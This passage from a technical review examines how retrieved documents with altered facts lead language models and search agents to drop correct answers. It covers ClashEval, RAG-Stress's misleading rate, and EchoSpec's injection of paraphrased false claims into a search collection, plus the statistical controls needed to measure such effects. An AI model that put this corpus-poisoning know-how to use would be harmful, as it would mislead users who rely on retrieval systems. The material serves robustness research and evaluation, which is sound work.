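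The upper limits require rather strange behaviour. Llama could have lost all its right answers only if every question it got right with the altered text was one it had got wrong from memory. Some gains are plausible, since the altered acts keep much of the original wording and may supply facts the model lacked, but gains on this scale are hardly plausible. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) derives tighter limits by assuming that the two outcomes are not negatively correlated. Here, that means a model is at least as likely to answer correctly with the altered text on questions it first got right as on the others. The losses then cannot exceed KR(1 − KC), which lowers the upper limits to 87% of the answers GPT-OSS 120B first got right and 68% of those Llama did. The assumption is reasonable, because some questions are easier than others with or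 without a document, but Llama's possible losses still range from about a third to about two thirds of the answers it first got right.

Dividing the questions into groups can narrow the range without this assumption, as *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows for experiments in general. Suppose a model scores 60% closed-book and 50% with altered documents, so its losses lie between 10% and 50% of all questions. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 50% on the easier half of the questions and rose from 30% to 50% on the harder half, its losses lie between 40% and 50% of the easier half and between 0% and 30% of the harder half. Averaging these limits puts the overall losses between 20% and 40%. Molfetta and colleagues could have narrowed their ranges by publishing closed-book accuracy for each type of legal relation, as they did for accuracy with documents.

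Adding the score with correct documents to the comparison helps to identify questions that a model answers correctly from memory and with the original text, but incorrectly with the altered text. The alteration is a more likely cause of these errors because the model answered correctly when given the original document. The share of such questions is at least KR + KG − KC − 1, if that number is positive. This minimum is 42% for GPT-OSS 120B in law and zero for Llama.

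### The same problem in clinical trials

Statisticians have long faced this problem with medical treatments. Wu and colleagues describe a drug that saves 80% of one group of patients and kills the other 20%. In a second group, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The average benefit is 60 percentage points in both groups, but a doctor would want to know which group a patient belonged to. Kallus calls the share of people harmed by a treatment the "fraction negatively affected", which corresponds to cell b. He proves that even unlimited data from a randomised trial cannot determine this share, except in special cases such as a group in which everyone has the same outcome under one of the treatments.

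A patient in an ordinary trial receives only one of the two treatments. *Informed decision‐making*, an overview of statistical methods for assessing medicines, explains that researchers can therefore observe only one of each participant's two potential outcomes. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed grouping people by the pair of outcomes they would have under the two treatments, an approach called principal stratification. The four cells of the table are groups of this kind.

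A language model, unlike a patient, can answer the same question under both conditions. Researchers who keep the individual answers can therefore count the four cells directly instead of calculating limits. Molfetta and colleagues had the answers needed to do this for every model, so the uncertainty about Llama comes from what they published rather than from the experiment.

Principal stratification is still useful when a document affects which answers enter the comparison. Suppose an altered text makes a model decline to answer the questions it finds hardest. Its accuracy on the remaining questions could rise even if the text misled it on several of them. A fair comparison would use only the questions that the model answers both with and without the alteration, and would count the new refusals separately. Comparing answers that cite the altered document with answers that don't has the same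 problem, because the document's content influences whether the model cites it.

### Equal scores, different answers

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions with definite answers, then changed only the labels on the answer options. The model got 39 right both times, but it changed 11 answers. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it is an illustration, not a typical case. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a tool for making small edits to test questions, reports the same effect on a larger scale. Swapping in easily confused words left average accuracy nearly unchanged for every model tested, but changed around fifty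 of each model's answers.

The standard significance test for paired results, introduced by Quinn McNemar in 1947, does not reveal changes that cancel out, because it compares the number of losses with the number of gains. If an edit makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the test shows no sign of an effect. That result is correct for average accuracy but misleading for someone who wants to know whether the edit changed any answers.

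Meaningless text can also change answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question with the nonsense and 20 without. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average, but by about 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The 26-point figure allows for the apparent fall that picking out the worst tenth would produce even if the nonsense had no effect. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, rose by 8.5 points with the nonsense added.

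The affected questions were different for each model, with an average correlation of zero between models on MMLU-Pro. An experimenter therefore can't use another model to identify and remove the unstable questions in advance. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but barely predicted whether it would rise or fall.

Adding documents to a retrieval system can change many of its answers without changing its accuracy much. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, enlarged the collection of web pages that a system searched and compared its answers to 400 questions before and after. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On 40 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small collection and a different answer both times with the large one. The new answers were not necessarily errors, since a larger collection can supply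 a missing fact.

### Scores below chance

A score below the 25% expected from guessing gives some information about individual answers, even without the four cells. GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% on the altered legal texts, about nine standard errors below 25%, so bad luck does not explain the result. Nor does a tendency to choose one letter, because each letter is the right answer to between 23% and 27% of the questions, and a model that always chose the same letter would score in that range.

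Confusion alone would pull accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing, so the altered texts must have made right options look wrong or wrong options look right. If they steered GPT-OSS 120B to wrong answers on some questions and left it guessing on the rest, the steered share must have been 46% of all questions. If the model instead kept its closed-book accuracy on the rest, that share would be 79%.

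A score above chance (25%) does not rule out steering. Llama's 31.8% could arise if the texts steered it to wrong answers on about a third of the questions and had no effect on the rest. A score below chance also does not show that a model chose the answer the document was meant to support, because an edit could make the right option look impossible and leave the model to guess among the other three.

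### Luck in the closed-book score

Some right answers are lucky guesses, and a model can lose them without reading anything misleading. A model that knows the answers to half the questions on a four-option test and guesses blindly on the rest would score 62.5% on average: 50% from knowledge and 12.5% from luck. A fifth of its right answers would therefore be lucky guesses. GPT-OSS 120B's closed-book score in law is almost exactly 62.5%.

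If the experimenter asks the same questions again, still with no document, only a quarter of the lucky guesses will be right a second time, so the model loses 15% of its correct answers. It gains the same number from questions it first guessed wrong, so its accuracy stays at 62.5%. If the experimenter selects only the questions the model got right the first time, the result will include the losses without the gains that offset them.

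Any measure that starts with this selection includes some of these spurious losses. The misleading rate, the share of first-right questions on which the model adopts the foil, includes fewer of them, because in this example only a third of the lost answers, or 5% of the first-right ones, would match the foil by chance. Net change in accuracy avoids the problem because chance produces gains as well as losses. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received complete evidence for each question, with or without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the hint reduced accuracy by a net 16.1 points. The paper's breakdown of what replaced the right answers is less reliable, because it depends on a single response per question in each condition.

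Lucky guesses make little difference to the result for GPT-OSS 120B. If it knew half the legal answers and guessed the rest, it must have lost at least 73% of the answers it knew, because it got so few right in total after reading the altered texts. For Llama, assuming that it also guessed whatever it didn't know implies that it knew only 29% of the answers. It got 31.8% right with the altered texts, so it may have kept everything it knew and changed only its guesses. Real models don't divide so neatly between knowing and guessing, but the calculation shows that Llama's scores establish little about whether the altered texts displaced its knowledge.

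*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) measured how strongly models favoured their correct answers, then made small changes to the French inputs. The answers that became wrong were often close to changing already. In three Qwen3 models, 83% to 96% of them came from the quarter of initially correct answers that the model had favoured by the narrowest margin.

Repeating the closed-book questions can help filter out lucky guesses. In the example above, keeping only questions that the model answers correctly three times in a row would reduce the share of lucky answers from 20% to 1.5%. This works only if guesses vary from one run to the next. When Satla and Nagaraj asked models to pick any one of four meaningless labels, Grok 3 chose the first in the list all 50 times. A model that favors one position in this way would repeat its lucky guesses, so the experimenter should also shuffle the options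 between runs.

### Six causes of the same drop

Even a complete table of losses and gains doesn't show why the answers changed. An altered document usually differs from the original in several ways, so an experiment needs a separate comparison for each possible cause.

| Possible cause of the drop | Control |
|---|---|
| The edit removed evidence for the right answer | Deletion only: remove the evidence and add nothing false |
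| The edit added support for a wrong answer | Insertion only: keep the evidence and add the false support, with the foil named in advance |
| The text became longer or its order changed | Neutral edit: change length and order by the same amount but leave the relevant facts alone |
| The model understood the task differently | The same instructions in every condition, with a neutral document in place of no document |
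| The scoring was wrong | A second scoring method, and a check by hand of the answers that changed |
| The model's answers vary at random | Repeated runs of every condition, including the unaltered one |

Molfetta and colleagues' altered fishing regulation combines the first three causes. If a model gets the herring question wrong, it may have relied on the added wording, which would be over-trust, or failed to find the relocated provisions on herring, which would be evidence neglect.

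When replacing a passage lowers accuracy, the loss of the original evidence can account for most of the drop. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) gave Qwen-3 8B five retrieved passages for each of 200 questions that required facts from more than one article. The model answered 58.5% correctly. When the researchers removed one passage, usually one that the model had reported using, accuracy fell to 28.5%. When they instead replaced that passage with one on a related topic that did not support the answer, accuracy fell to 27.0%. Losing the original passage accounts for nearly all of the second drop, so that drop alone is not evidence that the new passage misled the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, falling from 69% to 48% with removal and 49% with replacement. The new passages did not argue for a wrong answer, so the experiment does not show how much further a false passage would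 lower accuracy.

An experimenter who deletes only one supporting passage may wrongly conclude that the documents made no difference, because another passage may support the same answer. On 51 questions for which the system had retrieved at least two supporting passages, Jain and Vedam removed each one separately and then both together. In seven cases, the model answered correctly when either passage was removed but failed when both were. A deletion-only control should therefore remove every passage that supports the right answer.

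Insertion doesn't always isolate the effect of false information either. In the EU act that sets a threshold of 2,800 million ECU, changing the figure to 2,900 million removes the true number and adds a false one at once. An insertion-only version would contain both numbers, and that contradiction would be a warning sign that a consistent falsehood doesn't give. Researchers need to test the deletion, the insertion and the full replacement to see how the effects combine.

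Length probably doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between the original and altered legal texts, which average 2,327 and 2,222 words. Reordering is harder to rule out. Texts for questions about explicit repeals score 0.57 for similarity of order, where 1 means an identical sequence, while those for questions about extended validity score 0.71. GPT-OSS 120B was slightly less accurate on extended validity (7.5%) than on explicit repeals (8.7%), so more rearrangement did not go with lower accuracy here. But the two types of question also differ in other ways, and only reordering the same texts without changing their meaning would settle whether order affects accuracy.

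The closed-book condition differs from the others in its instructions as well as its lack of documents. Its legal prompt contains only a request for the letter of the right option and omits the guidance on close reading and misleading details. The drop from KR to KC therefore combines the effects of the text and the instructions. Comparing KG with KC avoids this problem, but the altered text may lack evidence that the original contained, so a drop from KG to KC could reflect missing evidence as much as reliance on false information.

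Naming the foil in advance lets researchers test whether false support had its intended effect. A model choosing at random among three wrong options would pick the foil in a third of its errors. A much higher share would suggest that the text steered the model to the foil, unless the model already favored it over the other wrong options. The closed-book and deletion-only answers would show whether it did. Molfetta and colleagues gave the rewriting model the correct answer and told it to lead readers to an incorrect one, but did not specify which. Their accuracy figures count all wrong answers alike.

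Scoring and random variation can both produce changes unrelated to the documents. Ning and Li ran the same system twice on the same evidence. The two answers disagreed 74.8% of the time when they had to match almost word for word, but only 10.9% of the time when a language model judged whether they meant the same thing. Between the small and large collections, the answers differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. Subtracting the 10.9% leaves about 10 points attributable to the change of documents, roughly half of what a single run on each collection would have suggested.

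## Editing one fact and following each answer

An experimenter can count harmful overrides directly by changing one fact in a passage and specifying in advance the foil, the wrong answer that the altered passage supports. The experimenter scores only the questions that the model first answered correctly without documents, and counts an override each time the model switches to the foil after reading the passage.

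### ClashEval: errors from slight to absurd

Early studies swapped one name for another in a passage. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, also varied how wrong the altered passage was. They tested six models on over 1,200 questions about drug dosages, news, Olympic records, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a web page, and the researchers then altered the answer in the page. They multiplied dosages, records and figures in the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

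When their own answer was right, GPT-3.5 still adopted the wrong content 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o 60.8%, Llama-3 8B 52.9%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 49.0%, Claude Sonnet 40.1% and Claude Opus 31.3%. The paper's best-known result, that models do this more than 60% of the time, therefore holds only for the two GPT models. All six models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

A model could score perfectly on this test by ignoring every document. The researchers therefore also looked at cases where the page was right and the model's closed-book answer was wrong. The models kept their wrong answer in only 4% to 7% of these cases, so in 2024 this kind of evidence neglect was much rarer than harmful override.

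Models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth, so the override rate depends on the size of the errors in the test. ClashEval includes drug doses ten times the correct amount, which a model can reject as implausible. A test limited to errors of 20% would probably have produced higher override rates from the same models.

Adding four similar documents alongside the altered page reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the error from 58% to 38%, and how often Claude Opus did from 29% to 24%. The extra documents also made the models worse at using a correct page. When only the page was right, Opus gave the page's answer 90% of the time when given the page alone, but 78% of the time with the extra documents.

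### Confidence as a predictor and as a remedy

Wu, Wu and Zou measured a model's confidence by the average probability it gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. In all six subjects, the model adopted the page's answer less often when it was more confident in its own. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so for each 10-point increase in probability, the model adopted the page's answer 1 to 4.5 points less often. Even the steepest slope leaves much of the variation unexplained.

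Later work suggests that the link is conditional. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how firmly a model knows a fact. When one false sentence preceded the question, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98% of the time, and the subject's popularity made almost no difference. In another condition, the conversation already contained the model's own answer before the false sentence appeared. GPT-5.5 then switched on 95% of the questions about obscure subjects but only 71% of those about popular ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's results were almost identical. These rates include questions that the models had first answered wrongly.

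Fouilhé and colleagues tested the related idea that models hold on to facts about frequently mentioned countries. They found this pattern in 17 of 31 models, but it disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Perhaps those models were trained on so much text that they learned even obscure capitals well, or perhaps word frequency is a poor measure of what was in their training data.

If a model's confidence predicts whether the page will override its own answer, a system might use that confidence to decide which answer to keep. ClashEval tested this by having the model answer with and without the page, then keeping the answer with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. However, comparing raw probabilities favours the page, because models give very high probabilities to nearly all the answers they take from a document. ClashEval therefore ranked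 each probability among others from the same condition, with or without the page, and compared the ranks, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 gained 16 and 15 points from the same procedure.

These accuracies match a pool in which the page was right in half the cases and the model's memory was right in the other half. The correction reduced GPT-4o's adoption of wrong pages from 61% to about 21%, but raised its rejection of right pages in favour of a wrong memory from 4% to about 17%. On these figures, the correction improves accuracy only if the page is wrong in at least a quarter of such conflicts, and in many document collections the page is probably wrong less often than that.

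Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, state the general point. Let π be the share of documents that are right. Any rule that ignores π has the expected score

S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0)

where S(1) is its score when every document is right and S(0) its score when every document is wrong. This is a straight line, and the best available rule changes as π changes, so a rule that is best in one collection can be beaten in another. Pham Van and Tran also reran ClashEval with Llama-3.1 8B on a version in which 89% of the documents were altered. A method that ignores the document and often declines to answer came out ahead of their own system, which weighs the document by an estimate of π. On the unaltered documents it finished 54 points behind, counting correct answers minus wrong ones. Rankings from a benchmark full of false documents are a poor guide to which method to use on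 a mostly accurate collection.

Confidence-based correction can also fail when a model is highly certain of a wrong answer. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that this can happen when a misleading passage changes an answer that was right without context. A system that compares the two answers' probabilities would then keep the wrong one.

### RAG-Stress and the misleading rate

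*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the one-edit design to fifteen systems in October 2026. Seven are large models that companies offer through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other four are search agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. The questions come from three existing sets: TriviaQA, SearchQA, and HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one article.

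The researchers illustrate an edit with an invented passage about the Aster Institute, founded in Northbridge in 1984. The only change in the altered version is that Northbridge becomes Southbridge. In the real passages, too, the replacement is always the same type of thing as the correct answer.

Let K be the set of questions that a model answers correctly closed-book. The misleading rate is

MR = (questions in K answered with the foil and not the correct answer) / (all questions in K)

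Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly from memory. If it gives the foil on 160 of those 800 after reading the altered passages, its MR is 20%. MR excludes the other 200 questions. An answer that names both the foil and the correct answer does not count as misled.

MR also leaves out cases where a model drops its correct answer without adopting the foil, which can be the more common response when the instructions permit it. Pham Van and Tran tested Llama-3.1 8B on 267 questions that it had answered correctly from memory. For each question, they gave it a set of facts with the crucial one falsified and allowed it to abstain. It answered 20% wrongly and only about 12% correctly, and abstained on the rest. Zhou and colleagues instructed their systems to return one short answer, so a model had little opportunity to report a conflict.

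### What the instructions change

Zhou and colleagues compared two instructions, Strict and Soft. Strict makes the documents the primary source of truth and requires an answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". Soft tells the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts. In one published case, the closed-book answer was Tomb Raider and the altered passage supported Uncharted. Llama-3 8B answered Tomb Raider under Soft and Uncharted under Strict.

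Under Strict, a model that gives the foil is following its instructions, even though the foil is factually wrong. Under Soft, giving the foil for a well-known fact is both factually wrong and contrary to the instructions, so the Soft figures are better evidence of over-trust.

The researchers also moved the edited sentence to the beginning, middle or end of its passage. The table gives the average MR on TriviaQA, in percent.

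| Systems | Strict, beginning | Strict, middle | Strict, end | Soft, beginning | Soft, middle | Soft, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | 20.3 | 20.2 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Open models | 34.5 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Search agents | 47.7 | 44.2 | 52.2 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 40.1 |

MR was higher under Strict for every system, on every question set and at every position. Averaged over systems and positions, the gap was 10.9 points on SearchQA, 11.8 on TriviaQA and 13.5 on HotpotQA. The direction of the gap is expected, since Strict calls for this behaviour. On TriviaQA, Strict had little effect on accuracy with the original passages, changing no group's average by more than half a point.

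The 12-point gap depends on the two instructions compared, so it isn't a general measure of the effect of telling a model which source to trust. Jeripity Venkata gave five models a single false sentence and told them to answer only from the document, and all five gave the foil almost every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the foil 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. His instructions were more absolute than Strict and Soft, and his models had nothing else to read.

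Under Strict, the API models gave the foil on only about a fifth to a quarter of the questions. Either they often failed to follow the instructions, or something else in the input supported the correct answer.

### Where the false sentence stands

Averaged over the fifteen systems, MR was highest when the false sentence came at the end of the passage and lowest when it came in the middle. This order held under both instructions and on all three question sets. On HotpotQA under the Strict instruction, for example, the rates were 41.3% at the end, 35.8% at the beginning and 32.8% in the middle. Not every system followed the pattern. On TriviaQA under the Strict instruction, GPT-5.6's MR stayed between 19.9% and 20.7% regardless of the sentence's position.

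When Zhou and colleagues compared the positions question by question, using 300 questions for each of two models, the results supported only part of the ordering. Under Strict, MR was about 10 points higher at the end than in the middle and about 7 points higher than at the beginning, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The difference between beginning and middle could be due to chance in both models, as could every position difference under Soft.

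The cause is also unclear. A sentence at the end of a passage may be closer to the point where the model starts its answer, but Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent effect of distance. When they put about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between a false statement and the question, the rate at which Pythia 2.8B followed the statement rose from 29% to 93%. In the Ministral-3 family, text of the same length lowered that rate by up to 39 percentage points. A developer could not safely predict the effect of position on one model from tests on another.

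### Checks on the edits and the scoring

An edit can fail to support the foil, or leave the correct answer visible elsewhere in the passage. Six annotators checked 1,000 of the altered passages, 200 from each of the three question sets and two medical sets. Two people judged each edit independently, and a third settled disagreements. Of these edits, 88.1% supported the foil, kept the original relation, read fluently and didn't reveal the correct answer. Restricting the comparison to these sound edits widened the gap between Strict and Soft slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so faulty edits did not cause the gap.

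Scoring errors were also modest. A program matched each answer to the foil or the correct answer, and human judges reviewed 450 of its decisions. They disagreed with 26, most often (12 cases) because of an alternative name or a formatting difference. The judges confirmed 143 of the 150 answers that the program had labelled as the foil. The sample contained equal numbers of each label, so these figures don't give the overall error rate.

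Rewording Strict and Soft without changing their meaning had little effect on the gap. Across the original and two paraphrases, it stayed between 10.8 and 11.6 points for one model and 7.8 and 9.3 for the other. The gap also remained in all six systems tested when models could write longer answers, or when their answers were sampled at random instead of taking the most probable words.

The medical tests used 1,000 questions in English from the US licensing exam and 1,000 different questions in Chinese from China's licensing exam. Here the foil was one of the question's wrong options.

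| Systems | English, Strict | English, Soft | Chinese, Strict | Chinese, Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | 24.0 | 11.1 | 23.1 | 10.8 |
| Open models | 40.3 | 23.4 | 44.9 | 26.7 |
| Search agents | 49.9 | 40.1 | 51.1 | 41.8 |

All fifteen systems had a higher MR under Strict in both languages. Differences between the languages are harder to interpret because the questions differ. Llama-3 8B had fewer known answers in Chinese (412, against 583 in English) and was easier to mislead in that language, while Qwen3-8B had more known answers in Chinese and was slightly harder to mislead. This would fit with models being easier to mislead about weakly known facts, but the Chinese questions may have been harder for Llama-3 8B and easier for Qwen3-8B.

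The medical rates are far lower than the losses in Molfetta and colleagues' experiment, where Gemini 2.5 Flash lost most of its correct answers on the US exam questions when given rewritten passages. The models, passages and instructions were different. One likely reason for the contrast is that a passage with a single false assertion still contains the rest of the evidence, while a rewriting that changes symptoms and test results together may leave nothing to contradict the foil.

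### More overrides, but no more corrections

In a separate audit, Zhou and colleagues kept every answer that compressed versions of Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-8B gave to 500 TriviaQA questions, which let them measure benefits as well as harms. The harmful override rate is MR averaged over three positions. In this test, position refers to where the whole passage appears among four passages. The beneficial correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects after reading the original passage.

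| | Questions | Soft | Strict | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, harmful override | 338 | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful override | 259 | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Llama-3 8B, beneficial correction | 162 | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, beneficial correction | 241 | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

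The Strict instruction clearly increased harmful override by false documents, and the researchers did not establish a gain in corrections. The intervals are narrow enough that a gain of more than about two points is unlikely for these models and questions.

This may not hold for every kind of question. The Soft instruction is to follow the document unless it conflicts with a well-known fact, so a model that doesn't know the answer should accept a correct passage under either instruction. Strict should help most when a model has firmly learned an answer that is now out of date, as with the football champions who lost their title after its training, but the audit did not select for such cases.

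It did compare how often the models gave the foil with the original and altered passages. On questions they had first answered correctly, the models gave the foil at most 0.3% of the time with the original passage and between 50% and 65% of the time with the altered one. Chance or an existing preference for the foil therefore explains almost none of the effect.

The audit's rates are much higher than those in the main experiment. On TriviaQA, Llama-3 8B averaged about 26% under Soft and 38% under Strict in the main experiment, compared with 50.5% and 64.5% in the audit. Qwen3-8B's rates also roughly doubled. In the audit, the three other passages came from unrelated questions and contained neither the foil nor the correct answer, so nothing in the input contradicted the edit. The compressed models and different selection of questions may also have contributed. MR evidently depends on the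 rest of the input as well as the model, so "Llama-3 8B is misled 26% of the time" would be a bad summary of either experiment.

### Different models, different questions

Each model's MR covers only the questions that model got right, so two models' rates describe different sets of questions. For example, a model might be able to answer 400 questions about famous facts and give the foil on 10% of them. After further training, it can also answer 200 questions about obscure facts, and it gives the foil on 40% of those. Its MR doubles to 20%, although it is no easier to mislead on any of the original 400 questions.

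This makes the table of model groups weaker evidence about models than about instructions. The set of questions stays the same when researchers compare Strict with Soft in one model, but changes when they compare GPT-5.6 with Mistral-7B. The fairer comparison uses only questions that both models answered correctly. On the 232 such questions in the audit, the increase from Soft to Strict was 17.7 points for Llama and 9.9 for Qwen. The direction stays the same, but the choice of questions alone changes Llama's figure by almost 4 points.

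A single closed-book answer is also weak evidence of knowledge, even though lucky guesses are rarer in open trivia than in a four-option exam. Sun and colleagues use a stricter consistency test and treat the facts that pass it as a lower bound on a model's knowledge. Because MR counts changes in answers, it can't distinguish the loss of a firm memory from the loss of a tentative one, though a repeated closed-book test or ClashEval's token probabilities would help.

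### When the model does its own searching

Zhou and colleagues switched off live search and gave every system the same fixed documents. This isolates how a model reads, but the search agents weren't trained to work this way. The test also left out the models from which the agents were trained. The agents' high rates under Soft, 36% to 40% on TriviaQA, therefore don't show that reinforcement learning made them easier to mislead.

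In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, left the true passage in place, and let the agents search. Of the answers that were correct with the clean collection, they counted how many switched to the false answer. This rate is not an MR because it starts from answers that were correct after searching, not from correct closed-book answers. One copy of the claim overturned 29% to 48% of the correct answers, depending on the model, and eight copies overturned 58% to 66%.

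Search-R1, one of the agents in RAG-Stress, switched four to five points more often than the model it was trained from. When Yang and colleagues repeated the training, 63% to 69% of correct answers switched with eight copies, compared with 61% for the original model. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to increase switching, but only slightly. In RAG-Stress, the search agents switched 13 points more often on average than the open models on TriviaQA under Soft, so most of that difference probably has other causes, such as the underlying models or the unfamiliar format.

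Live search also revealed a failure that an experiment with supplied documents would miss, because the copies could keep a model from finding the true passage. They filled the top search results, and Search-R1 stopped searching sooner, after an average of 1.9 queries instead of 2.5. Across the three models that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, the share of searches that reached the true passage fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight. With eight copies, models were misled on 25–34% of questions when they reached the true passage, no more often than with one copy, and on 70–85% when they did not. Some of that difference may arise because models find the true passage more often on easier questions, but it still suggests that much of the damage happened before the model had seen both versions.

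## When models do not use correct evidence

Many of the search agents' errors were at least partly search failures, because the model never received the correct passage. Even when a model does receive it, a wrong answer has more than one possible explanation.

Suppose a question asks which of two bridges opened first, and the input contains a page on each. A model might answer incorrectly because it overlooked one of the dates, used a date learned in training instead, or compared the two dates incorrectly. The first two are evidence neglect, and the third is a reasoning failure. A correct answer may also come from training, in which case the model did not need the pages.

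A clean test for neglected evidence therefore needs the model to answer each question three times. It should be wrong when it answers closed-book, which shows that it needs the passages, and right when it receives only the supporting passages, which suggests that it can do the reasoning. If it is wrong again when those passages are mixed with others in a realistic input, it has probably neglected them. The GII of Molfetta and colleagues omits the second step, so it counts reasoning failures as neglect.

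Many researchers have used false passages as a shortcut. If a passage supports an answer that the model would never give otherwise, the answer shows whether the model followed the passage or its memory. But a model that keeps its memorised answer is then factually right, so the experiment measures evidence neglect only if models treat true and false passages alike. ClashEval gives some reason to doubt this, because its models resisted altered pages far more often than correct ones. However, the correct pages were tested on questions the models had first got wrong, where their memories were presumably weaker.

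### Swapped names

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced every mention of the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. In their opening example, the altered passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answers that the United States fought Germany in the First World War.

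They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then sorted its new answers into the original answer, the substitute and anything else, and calculated

memorisation ratio = original / (original + substitute)

The ratio leaves out the third group. If a model gave the original answer to 20 questions, the substitute to 30 and something else to 50, its ratio would be 40%, although it gave the original answer to only a fifth of the questions. A low ratio is also ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have known the original answer to some questions, so following the passage on those questions involved no conflict.

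The main model was T5, which the researchers trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. On questions close to the training data, the version trained on Natural Questions, a general question set, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the version trained on news questions up to 75%. For the Natural Questions model, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on its training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but 1.5% on new questions with new answers.

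The training probably caused much of this. When the search program used in training returned less relevant passages, the ratio rose, as expected if the model had learned not to rely on the text for the answer. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the 27.1% to 1.9%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions with new answers from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model had been failing to use some correct evidence too. This is stronger evidence of that failure than the Taiwan example, because the passages for these questions were genuine.

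Memory doesn't explain every failure to give the substituted answer. Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that can only copy text from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero, yet after the answer in the passage was swapped, it copied something other than the substitute at least 15% of the time.

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models read many passages at once. When the researchers altered every passage, memorisation remained at between 2% and 15%. When they altered only some, the models favoured the original answer, but this does not show that the models relied on memory, because the unaltered passages still supported that answer.

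### Fluent counter-evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models did not follow swapped passages because the swaps made little sense. They asked eight models, including GPT-4, for an answer and supporting background, then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer. An automatic check confirmed that each passage supported its answer, and the researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer when given its own background text. Each model then chose between its first answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

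They also made swapped versions of the background texts to compare with the freshly written passages. One swapped passage stated that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington. The models often kept their first answers when given swapped passages, even though the prompt told them to use the passage. With the freshly written passages, the models mostly changed their answers to match the text. When two such passages opposed a model's answer and none supported it, the memorisation ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, a set of simple factual questions. It ranged from 2.6% to 44.9% on StrategyQA, where a yes-or-no answer depends on several facts, so the models did not always follow the text.

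Coherence is a plausible explanation, but the two kinds of passage also differ in that the swapped text still mentions the Washington Monument, which is a clue to the original answer. A model that answers Washington may have detected that one word doesn't fit the rest of the passage, which would be a sensible use of evidence however the answer is scored.

Xie and colleagues' second finding is that models show "a strong confirmation bias" towards memory when some passages support the model's remembered answer and others support a conflicting one. With one passage for each answer, though, the memorisation ratios on PopQA ranged from 43.0% for ChatGPT to 65.4% for GPT-4, and a model with no preference would score 50%. Six of the eight models scored above 50%, some only slightly. The strongest evidence for the claim comes from GPT-4, which kept its own answer half the time when two of the three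 passages contradicted it.

For some models, the order of the passages mattered more. Llama-2 7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second. Each model had also written the first supporting passage itself, so a preference for familiar wording could be mistaken for a preference for familiar facts. The memorised answers were often wrong (ChatGPT's were wrong on 44% of the PopQA questions), so models sometimes ignored correct evidence by keeping their answers, though in other cases they were right to keep them.

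### Do three regimes explain the disagreement?

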